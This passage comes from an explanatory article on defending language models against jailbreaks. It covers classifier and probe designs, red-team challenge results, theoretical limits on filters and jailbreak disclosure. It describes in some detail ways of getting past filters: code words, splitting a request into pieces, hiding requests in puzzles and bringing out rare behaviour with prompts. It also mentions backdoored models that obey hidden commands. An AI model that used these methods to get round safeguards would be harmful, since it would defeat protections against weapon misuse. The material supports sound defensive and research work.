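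A model that had only memorised its training attacks would be unlikely to do this well. The results are still lower than those for many of the more familiar attacks. Unfamiliarity can't explain the whole gap, because the test attacks were deliberately chosen to be harder. Many of the held-back attacks also came from GPT-Red itself, so they may resemble the training attacks in ways that a new attack devised by a person would not.

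Role probes could help settle whether training has taught GPT-5.6 to recognise where text comes from. If it has, fake reasoning in a user's message should register internally as the user's text. If the fake reasoning still registers as the model's own, the model is probably relying on other clues to reject the attack. Outsiders can't run these probes on GPT-5.6 unless OpenAI gives them access to the model's internal activity.

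Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, told MIT Technology Review that developers' combined defences have made leading models much harder to attack with prompt injection, but that it isn't clear this will be enough for highly sensitive uses. OpenAI expects to be working on prompt injection for years, according to its account of the attacker it built for its browsing assistant. Developers therefore back up trained refusals with separate classifiers for the most dangerous subjects.

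## Guarding dangerous subjects with dedicated classifiers

If the bank rents a recent model from Anthropic, it also gets classifiers that check conversations for help with chemical or biological weapons. The bank can't adjust these classifiers.

The main purpose of dedicated classifiers is to stop universal jailbreaks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, argue that someone without scientific training would need detailed, correct answers to nearly every question that came up while making a weapon, and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. In their simple model, based on their most successful tester, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. If the steps were independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten of ten steps would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak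 removes this obstacle because the technique that works for the first question also works for the other nine, so the steps are no longer independent.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and what is forbidden. For chemical weapons, the allowed part includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the forbidden part includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's announcement of the work, gives a shorter example in which recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas aren't. Sharma and colleagues consider the allowed part essential for limiting over-refusal. It serves the same purpose as the bank's decision to answer "What is a bond?" while declining "Should I buy this bond?"

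A language model without safety training then writes questions for every category on the list and answers them. Another model removes any refusals. Software makes many versions of each example by translating it, rewording it or putting it in the style of a known jailbreak. Another program takes descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and generates new attacks, some spread over several messages. The researchers add harmless questions from contractors to reduce false positives.

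They use these examples to train two classifiers, which are themselves language models. The input classifier checks the user's message. The output classifier checks the answer without seeing the question, so a coded answer might get past it. To prevent this, the input classifier also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with the model.

When a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can revise the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

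### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

Users see an answer as it is generated, so the output classifier has to work before the answer is complete. After every token, it estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful, and the software stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Anthropic's system is meant to stop before the harmful part, whereas the Chinese chatbots described earlier often remove an answer after most of it has reached the browser.

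Training such a classifier is awkward because each example has one label for the whole answer, while the classifier needs a score at every token. Sharma and colleagues begin by training each token's score separately and gradually switch to the highest score so far. If s_t is the score after token t, the training uses

(1 − ω) × s_t + ω × (highest score so far)

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. The highest score matches how the classifier works in use, since a single score above the threshold ends the answer and a lower score later can't bring it back. But using only the highest score from the start can make training unstable, because only one token in each answer would then affect what the classifier learns.

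The software around the classifier also has to work. In one test, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens, roughly a paragraph, after the classifier had flagged an answer. One tester's report seemed to describe a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the error.

### What the first version achieved

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 of them actively participated. They tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, they spent more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports. None of the reported jailbreaks got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, and none got fully detailed answers to more than five.

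The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site, which made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues found where its protection came from by testing a random tenth of the testers' messages against different combinations of safeguards.

| Safeguards | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Trained refusals | about 14% |
| Trained refusals and input classifier | 2% |
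| Trained refusals and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low probably because testers had altered the questions so much that even an unprotected model no longer gave the forbidden details. Trained refusals stopped few of the remaining attacks, and the classifiers stopped most of them. This comparison somewhat understates how well trained refusals work, since they do much better against plainly worded requests.

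For the next version, the researchers used smaller classifiers, described far more allowed content in the constitution and reset the thresholds. They tested it on chemical weapons with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, and the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to generate the model's answers.

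In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model protected in this way. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline. Successful participants' methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

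The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept triggering them.

Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal of its two-month test, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The test did find such gaps, as nine of the reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail. That would not be enough for a novice who needs all ten answers, but a trained chemist might already know all but two.

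### Checking the question and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two further ways around the original design. An attacker can split a request into harmless-looking pieces, scatter them through a longer text and have the model put them together. An attacker can also get the model to answer in innocent-sounding code words, which works because the output classifier isn't given the message that explains them.

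These disguises also make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Under two such attacks, it scored 49% and 32%. An attacker who uses them therefore gets worse help, but the gap between the two scores suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

Anthropic's answer was an exchange classifier, which checks each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It made the system 50% more expensive to run, so Cunningham and colleagues added a cheaper first stage. In the final version, from January 2026, this is a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity:

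score = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the long list of numbers that the model's layers produce for the current token, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability. The model has already calculated a to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one of Google's open models, the probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

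During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't get an answer flagged. Many harmful answers open with a harmless introduction, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat that introduction as suspicious because the whole answer is labelled harmful. The researchers instead give each token a weight that grows exponentially with its score. A low-scoring introduction then has little effect on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer has a large effect.

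When the probe's score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a trained language model checks the conversation again. The final score combines both scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, but in this arrangement a false alarm usually results only in a little extra computing.

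Combining a probe with a separate classifier helps because they make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues that attackers find the model's internal activity much harder to manipulate than its output. But Ye and colleagues' experiments with fake reasoning showed that attackers can still manipulate internal activity.

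The table compares the versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
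| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe (January 2026) | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is the clearest improvement. Anthropic puts the total at about 1% extra computing, down from 23.7%.

The gain in robustness is less certain, because testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in the final system, in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours. At the older system's rate, they would have found an average of 3.7 in that many attempts. If discoveries were independent, the chance of finding one or none at that rate would be about 12%, so luck could explain the difference.

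Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the small 2025 sample. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.073% for the older design, and from that baseline the drop is about a third.

At the bank, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 50 blocked messages a day, nearly all of them blocked by mistake. Suppose one message in a million asks for help with a weapon and the system catches it. The system would also wrongly block about 499 others in that million, so its precision would be only 0.2%, but the mistakes would affect just one message in 2,000.

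OpenAI described its own two-stage system in 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage is a fast classifier that decides whether a text is about biology. If it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines the text. Anthropic's first stage instead looks directly for jailbreak attempts. Both designs save money by not running the second stage on most conversations, but OpenAI's depends on recognising the subject, so an attacker who disguised a biology question as something else might keep the second classifier from running.

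### Testing with attackers who know the defence

Developers can easily test a classifier on a collection of old jailbreaks. The result is hard to interpret, because people wrote those attacks to beat other systems, while a real attacker would look for weaknesses in the new one.

In Anthropic's 2025 automated test on chemical weapons, no single technique got answers to all ten questions, which suggested that the classifiers stopped universal jailbreaks. But people who attacked a similar system found one within a week. They could study its responses and change their approach, while the automated test used a fixed set of prompts.

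Sharma and colleagues told their testers how the system was built. An attacker with enough time can learn a good deal about a system by trial and error, as Ablove and colleagues did with the Chinese keyword filters. If the testers had known nothing about the design, they might have failed only because they hadn't yet discovered that there were two classifiers. The code-word attack, for example, makes sense only to someone who suspects that the output classifier doesn't have access to the question.

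Motivated attackers also target the weakest part of a system, which isn't always the classifier. In the two-month test, testers produced many of the best-scoring reports by exploiting the grading. They collected points by getting very long answers that mentioned many of the expected details, or by rewording questions so mildly that the answers were of little use for a weapon. The prize money also gave them no reason to seek more than half the detail an unprotected model would give.

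The results also depend on the testers' skill. In the paid programme, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system that had no probe, despite 569,000 attempts. Experts outside the programme found some, but needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues tested the final version with the same kind of paid programme, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. This suggests that finding one would take more than an ordinary participant's time and skill, but it doesn't rule out that one exists.

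### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model to a small number of trusted partners as Claude Mythos 5 and to the public as Claude Fable 5. The public version has extra classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on building competing frontier models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both versions, the cybersecurity safeguards use the same sequence of a probe and a trained classifier.

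According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's cybersecurity classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding security flaws, which both attackers and defenders need to do. A safety margin beyond these covers requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

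The margin reduces the damage from a jailbreak as well as the number of missed requests. If the bank's margin includes requests to define "dividend", a customer who tricks the assistant into defining it has got past the filter but learned nothing that the bank wanted to withhold. Similarly, a minor jailbreak of Fable 5 may reach only the harmless requests in the margin. At the end of June, Anthropic judged that all the jailbreaks reported by then were of this kind. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement, because it depends on where the company draws the line between harmless and ambiguous requests.

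When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model answers instead, and the app tells the user. At launch, this model was Claude Opus 4.8. Triggering the fallback gives users nothing they couldn't get by choosing Opus directly. In a test where models try to exploit flaws in part of the Chrome browser, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. Fable 5 therefore performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

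Deployers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get no fallback model unless they set one up. By default, a flagged request is blocked and the software receives a reason. If the bank used Fable 5, a customer who asked whether a strange attachment could have stolen her password might trigger the cybersecurity classifier. She would then get an error or a stock reply, unless the bank had set up a second model to answer her.

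Anthropic says the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. They mostly affected users in the guarded fields. Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions at launch. In late June, after a reported bypass, Anthropic added a classifier that also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

### Narrowing the biology block

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains the broad block. The company's tests indicated that the model could give serious help to someone developing a biological weapon. Harmful and beneficial work can also look the same, since making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months.

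To narrow the block, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. It then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 can now help with lab results, symptoms, biology lessons and more clinical work.

It still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists can't use it for much of their research. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and ambiguous requests. But the company gives no before-and-after figure for the requests it misses, so it's hard to tell how much of the 85% came from more accurate classification and how much from accepting more risk.

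The same question arises with Claude Fable 5.1, which followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that lets users search for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at cyberattacks. It describes false positives in this area as uses the classifier isn't intended to block, so harmless requests deliberately included in the margin may not count.

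No classifier can separate a vaccine researcher from an attacker if both send the same words. Anthropic therefore also vets biologists and lets those it approves use its models with fewer restrictions. Vetting adds information that isn't in the conversation, but researchers have to apply and wait for approval.

### How long expert attackers need

The UK government's AI Security Institute tries to break developers' safeguards before criminals do. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk that mentions recent work on GPT-5, Xander Davies reports some of the institute's results as the time his team needed to find a universal jailbreak.

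| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes for the older | Over 7 hours for the newer |
| One model, different subjects | About 10 minutes for other harmful subjects | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The team had broken every model it had tried. Davies calls the time needed a rough measure, and it depends heavily on the attackers. The team broke the older model in the first comparison with a public attack it already knew, so it spent little of the 10 minutes searching. A beginner might have needed days to break the newer model, while a team with better tools might have needed an hour.

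Davies argues that the gains came mainly from developers' work on safeguards, such as separate classifiers and extra training, and much less from models becoming generally more capable. In a competition the institute ran with Gray Swan, models with higher scores on a science test were only slightly harder to break, whereas the difference between his two models was about fortyfold.

His comparison between subjects is even better evidence. One model took 5 hours to break on biology but 10 minutes on other subjects. General capability can't explain the gap, because the model was the same. Something specific to biology must explain it, and developers had concentrated their work there. The figures come from only a few unnamed models, though, so they don't show how large the effect usually is.

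Newer results from the institute are less precise. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that an outside bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but that the institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a complete universal jailbreak by the end of June. In September, the company had no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

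Seven hours gives limited protection, because an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak once can reuse it or give it to others, who then need only minutes. The extra time helps most if the developer is reviewing accounts and can close the attacker's account before he succeeds. Davies also expects attacks to grow more sophisticated as defences improve, and he thinks developers are a long way from stopping dedicated attackers.

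The classifiers also protect only the service they run on. Davies has seen much less progress with models that attackers can alter themselves. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 acknowledges that a determined state could have a significant chance of accessing the unprotected model's biological capabilities, for example by stealing its files.

The bank's ban on investment advice gets none of this protection. The bank could write its own constitution and train a classifier from it, but it couldn't build a probe without access to the model's internal activity, and it probably wouldn't pay testers for thousands of hours of work. That effort would be excessive for fund tips anyway, because anyone willing to spend a day getting one out of the model could easily find others elsewhere.

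## Whether any filter can be guaranteed

Testing alone can't guarantee that a filter is safe, because a guarantee would have to cover every message an attacker could send. Three groups of researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, no such guarantee is possible. Their proofs apply to a deployed chatbot only if it meets those conditions.

### A puzzle the filter has no time to solve

An input filter usually uses much less computing power than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that an attacker can sometimes exploit this gap.

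In this setting, a filter checks prompts sent to a powerful, untrusted model. The filter's makers may try any prompt on the model while they train the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's internals. It must run much faster than the model. It must also let nearly all innocent prompts through, because otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. Making such a puzzle is quick, but solving it takes a chosen number of steps, t, that have to happen one after another, so extra processors don't help. In the original version, the solver squares a number r over and over, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. The solution is

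r^(2^t) mod n

The puzzle's maker knows the two prime numbers that multiply to n, which gives him a shortcut. There is no known way for anyone else to avoid the t squarings. Cryptographers have worked for decades with the assumption that no such way exists, but they haven't proved it.

The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker encrypts a forbidden request so that only someone who solves the puzzle can read it.
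2. He hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an ordinary-looking prompt. A program that writes text makes random choices among plausible words, and he replaces the random numbers behind those choices with his own data.
3. The filter may be able to extract this data, but it can't distinguish the data from random numbers without solving the puzzle. If the puzzle takes 100 million steps and the filter has to decide within one million, it runs out of time.
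4. The model extracts the data, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

If the filter blocks this prompt, it will also block harmless ones, because it can't tell them apart. But this holds only if the input can carry enough information to hide the puzzle. A single click on a menu of 300 buttons carries only about 8 bits, which is far too little.

The main theorem covers filters limited to far fewer than t^ε steps, where t is the number of steps the puzzle takes and ε is some constant between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and the puzzle took a trillion steps, the filter would be limited to well under a million. The formula describes how the filter's limit grows with t, so it can't show whether a particular classifier is weak enough for the theorem to apply.

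Ball and colleagues also prove stronger versions under other conditions. Some cover every filter that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Cryptographers treat anything slower as infeasible.

| What the filter checks | Special condition | Filters that fail | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | None beyond a model built to solve the puzzle | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
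| Prompt | Attacker and model share a secret key | All polynomial-time filters | One-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse |
| Prompt | Attacker uses a public key belonging to the model | All polynomial-time filters | Public-key encryption |
| Prompt and answer | Harm is hard to recognise from the answer | All polynomial-time filters, including ones slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles |

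The last row covers the theorem on output filters. It assumes that the real world determines whether an answer is harmful, and that neither the model nor the filter can check this in advance. In the proof, whether an answer is harmful depends on a puzzle hidden in the answer, which the filter can't solve in time.

Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They are concerned with subtler cases, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of client. A fund recommendation is much easier to identify, because anyone can recognise one by reading it.

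### A model built to be attacked

The input-filter theorem takes an ordinary model and constructs a new one around it that looks for hidden puzzles and solves them, so it doesn't show that any existing chatbot is vulnerable. As Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) state in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, the theorem rules out guarantees against an attacker and a model that work together, but it doesn't cover attacks on a fixed, honestly trained model.

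Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but they see the result as a warning against overconfidence. They point out that flaws in cryptographic systems have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole more than $60 million through a weakness in the blockchain platform Ethereum that had looked like a theoretical edge case. They conclude that nobody can make a model safe without access to its internals.

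That conclusion matters most to a deployer that can't inspect the model it rents. If someone had tampered with the bank's model so that it obeyed hidden commands, the bank couldn't rely on a small input filter to find every prompt that triggered them. The theorem is weaker evidence about an honestly trained model.

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* claims that the result should hold for any filter-based system, which is more than the theorem proves. It also describes a practical attack. Jaiden Fairoze, a researcher at Berkeley, and his colleagues got forbidden requests past the filters on Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok by hiding them in a simple puzzle that the models could solve and the filters couldn't. The attack used no real cryptography and no specially built model, so it shows that the gap in computing power between filters and models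 can matter in practice, though a better filter might still catch that particular puzzle.

Marinov and Fitzgerald note that the main theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, although an attacker might fool such a filter with prompts designed for it. Ball and colleagues object that such a filter would need protection of its own, and that anyone who had one they trusted could use it instead of the untrusted model. They give the same reply to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who proposed in 2025 that a trustworthy AI without goals of its own could check more dangerous systems. The objection is less convincing when the filter is good at judging requests but bad at the model's job.

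Running a powerful filter only on messages that a weaker filter flags as suspicious, as OpenAI's two-stage system does for biology, can reopen the gap, because an attacker then has to fool only the weaker filter.

Anthropic's probes are different because they use the main model's internal activity. In the proof, the model has to decrypt the request before answering it, so a probe might detect the request at that point. The theorem doesn't rule this out or guarantee that it would work.

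The model may still refuse a request that gets past the filter. In the proof, the new model answers a hidden request almost exactly as the original model would answer the same request in plain words, so an attacker gains nothing by hiding a request that the original would refuse.

Ball and colleagues also considered filters that reword a prompt instead of blocking it, which might destroy anything hidden in the wording. They show that a hidden request could survive if there were a watermark, a concealed mark in text, that survived the same rewording. That result depends on watermarks stronger than any that researchers can currently prove secure. The 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference accepted the study, which also appeared there under the more cautious title *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

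### Judging text by its meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that filters face a problem even without a gap in computing power. They use Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program will behave in some forbidden way.

No checker can always tell whether a program would delete a bank's customer records. A program might first run a calculation unrelated to the records and then delete them. It would delete them only if the calculation finished, so a checker that was always right could tell whether any given calculation will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

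Chatbots can write programs, and users can give them program-like instructions, so the theorem has some bearing on filters. But Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and limited message lengths. The theorem also rules out only perfect decisions. A filter could block every program it can't verify, but it would also refuse many harmless ones.

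Their result on output filters does cover messages of limited length. Given one answer that the filter allows and one that it blocks, the user and the model could agree on a reversible code in which the first stands for the second. The allowed answer would then give the user the forbidden content, so a filter that judges by meaning would have to block it too. The same reasoning applies to every allowed answer. A filter that examines only answers, and doesn't know what codes the user knows, must therefore allow everything or block everything.

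In practice, the model has to apply the code accurately, and the user has to choose it without knowing the answer in advance. This result also doesn't apply to a filter that reads the whole conversation, as Glukhov and colleagues point out, because it may find the user's explanation of the code. Anthropic's exchange classifier has this advantage.

### Forbidden answers from permitted parts

A user can also avoid codes and ask for harmless pieces of a forbidden answer in separate conversations. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. They write the forbidden text as

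w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where e₁ to eₙ are the permitted pieces and S is the knowledge of how they fit together. Their examples are malicious programs made of functions that each have ordinary uses.

A customer of the bank might ask in one conversation what kinds of savers usually hold bond funds, and in others how far such funds have fallen in bad years and how charges reduce returns. The bank's rule permits general explanations like these. Together, they give him much of what he would need to choose a fund, even though no single conversation contains advice.

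No filter that checks one conversation at a time can reliably stop a user from splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, because the missing context is in other conversations or known only to the user. Reviewing the user's account could link the requests, unless they came from several accounts.

The attack requires a user who knows which pieces to request and how to combine them. In an extreme example from Glukhov and colleagues, a model that can output single letters can supply any text, but only to someone who already knows what to spell. A trained chemist can therefore use this method more easily than a novice. The risk is greater if the model will also explain how the pieces fit together.

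Even a chatbot limited to fixed answers could, in theory, leak forbidden text. If it can send only two different answers, a user could have it use one for 0 and the other for 1, and so receive the text one bit at a time. The bank's 300 approved answers could carry up to 8.2 bits each, so a 200-character fund recommendation, at 8 bits per character, would take at least 195 messages. The bank's software still guarantees that no customer will read a fund recommendation on the screen, but it doesn't prevent a customer from decoding one from the sequence of answers.

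This worst case assumes that the model follows the instructions without mistakes. The bank could remove the vulnerability by using a small classifier that contains no information about funds to choose the answers. A customer who sent 195 strange messages would also stand out in the bank's logs.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat filtering as a security problem rather than rely on a better classifier. They recommend controlling who can use which functions and monitoring what users do. Anthropic's vetting of biologists follows this approach.

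### Rare behaviour that a prompt can bring back

Trained refusals have a theoretical limit of their own. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model's output as a mixture of two sources:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ produces text with some unwanted behaviour, P₊ produces well-behaved text, and α is the weight of P₋ before the user writes anything. Safety training makes α small. But a prompt changes the weights, because a language model tends to continue a text in the same manner. Each sentence that is more typical of P₋ than of P₊ moves weight towards P₋.

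Suppose α is one in a billion and each such sentence multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by e⁵, or about 148. The odds are still about two to one against P₋ after four sentences, but about 72 to one in its favour after five.

The theorem gives a prompt length, in sentences, that is enough to bring out the behaviour:

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

β (5 in the example) measures how strongly an average sentence separates the two sources. ε is the difference allowed to remain between the model's behaviour and that of P₋. Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the behaviour another billion times rarer adds only about four sentences.

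A system prompt with instructions to behave well increases the required length of a jailbreak prompt roughly in proportion to the system prompt's own length. Generating 100 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only about one sentence to the required length when β is 5.

The theorem has three main conditions:

- The unwanted source has some weight, however small.
- It remains distinguishable from the well-behaved source as the text grows longer.
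- It keeps producing the unwanted behaviour whatever the prompt.

Besides the first condition, the theorem requires a source that produces the behaviour consistently. The first condition alone isn't enough because language models normally give every possible text some tiny probability, including a correct weapon recipe that they could produce only by luck. If training removed the consistent source altogether, the theorem wouldn't apply.

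Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They trained a copy to be disagreeable and used its sentences as prompts for the original. The original began to turn disagreeable after about three sentences, close to the predicted length. A standard protective instruction delayed the change by about one sentence.

The experiment supports the mechanism, but disagreeableness is much easier to bring out than expert help with a weapon. The copy was also only a stand-in for P₋, which researchers can't extract from a real model. The prompts consisted of the unwanted behaviour itself, so a separate input filter might have recognised them.

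Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the same model before safety training. They conjecture that this training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with the right prompt. They recommend controlling a model's internal activity while it runs, which their theorem doesn't cover.

### What an attack would cost

All these results concern worst-case messages. A bank customer who asks for a fund tip doesn't hide a time-lock puzzle in her question, so the theorems don't change the error rates the bank measures on ordinary traffic.

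The theorems also don't show how hard it is to attack a real chatbot. Ball and colleagues' attacker can write prompts quickly, but only for a model built to decode them. Wolf and colleagues calculate the length of the prompt an attacker needs, not the time it takes to find one. The theorems would hold whether an attack took seven years to find or the seven hours Davies's team needed. Developers can therefore keep making attacks harder, even if they can never rule them out.

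Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model avoids part of the problem. A hidden request can't extract facts the model never learned, and a prompt that makes the model willing to help doesn't make its instructions correct. EleutherAI filtered training documents to provide this kind of protection. A user could still paste in the missing information or combine answers that are harmless on their own. Filtering training data also suits specialist subjects better than everyday ones such as investing, which overlap with what the bank's assistant has to know.

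## The steps of fixing a jailbreak and where the time goes

No filter is guaranteed to stop every attack, so the bank and its developer need a routine for repairing failures. Suppose a customer reports that the assistant recommends particular funds when he puts his question inside a short story. The bank could block his exact phrase within minutes, but it would take much longer to find out how often the trick works, what other forbidden answers it produces, and which legitimate customers a fix would block.

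Ordinary software faults are often easier to trace. If the bank's website charges the wrong fee for a transfer to Norway, a programmer can enter the same transfer, get the same wrong fee and follow the calculation to the faulty line. Once she corrects that line, the fee for that transfer is right every time. When a language model recommends funds inside a story, there is no single line to correct, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that also produce all its other answers. The story trick also relies on an ability the bank wants to keep, since customers often ask about imagined situations ("Suppose I lost my card in Spain").

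A few jailbreaks come from ordinary bugs in the software around the model, such as the one that let up to 128 extra tokens through in Anthropic's test. Programmers can fix those in the usual way.

### Getting the report to the right people

The bank can change only its own filters and system prompt. If the customer had obtained help with a weapon, the bank would have to pass his report to the developer, which may have no suitable channel for it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks as of August 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google's users can mark an answer as unsafe, but they can't describe the method behind it, and they get no acknowledgement. In October 2025,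 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes that reward people for finding jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher has to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then grades her finding against criteria she can't see. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. It's unclear whether these agreements let her warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

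Anthropic's channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, has looser rules. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, but submissions are unpaid. Submitters can also report the finding to other affected developers, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because criminals can use a published jailbreak until the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a time limit on that secrecy, as is common for software flaws. Since 1988, the coordination centre CERT/CC has taken reports of such flaws, alerted the affected companies and arranged for publication after a fix. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, though it still depends on developers'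 cooperation. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper's own report went unanswered, so both have a stake in the matter. But they base much of their case on the programmes' terms, which they quote.

Developers can also warn one another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. The agreement is voluntary, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much members use it.

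### Reproducing something that happens only sometimes

An engineer at the bank pastes the customer's story into the assistant and gets a refusal. The report may still be right. Kumari's *Explained* cites Microsoft's warning that models can respond differently to similar inputs, so an attack that fails once may work when someone repeats or modifies it. If the story works 5% of the time, ten attempts have a 60% chance of all failing, and the engineer needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

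She also needs to recreate the conditions under which the trick worked. A customer's screenshot may omit the earlier messages that made it work, and it won't show the system prompt, the model version or the settings that control how random the answers are. If the bank's logs don't contain these, she has to guess. If the subject is dangerous, she also needs an expert to judge the answer, because fluent instructions may be wrong.

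The same randomness slows testing after a repair. The engineer needs about 600 failed attempts in a row to show that the original story now works less than 0.5% of the time.

### Judging how serious it is

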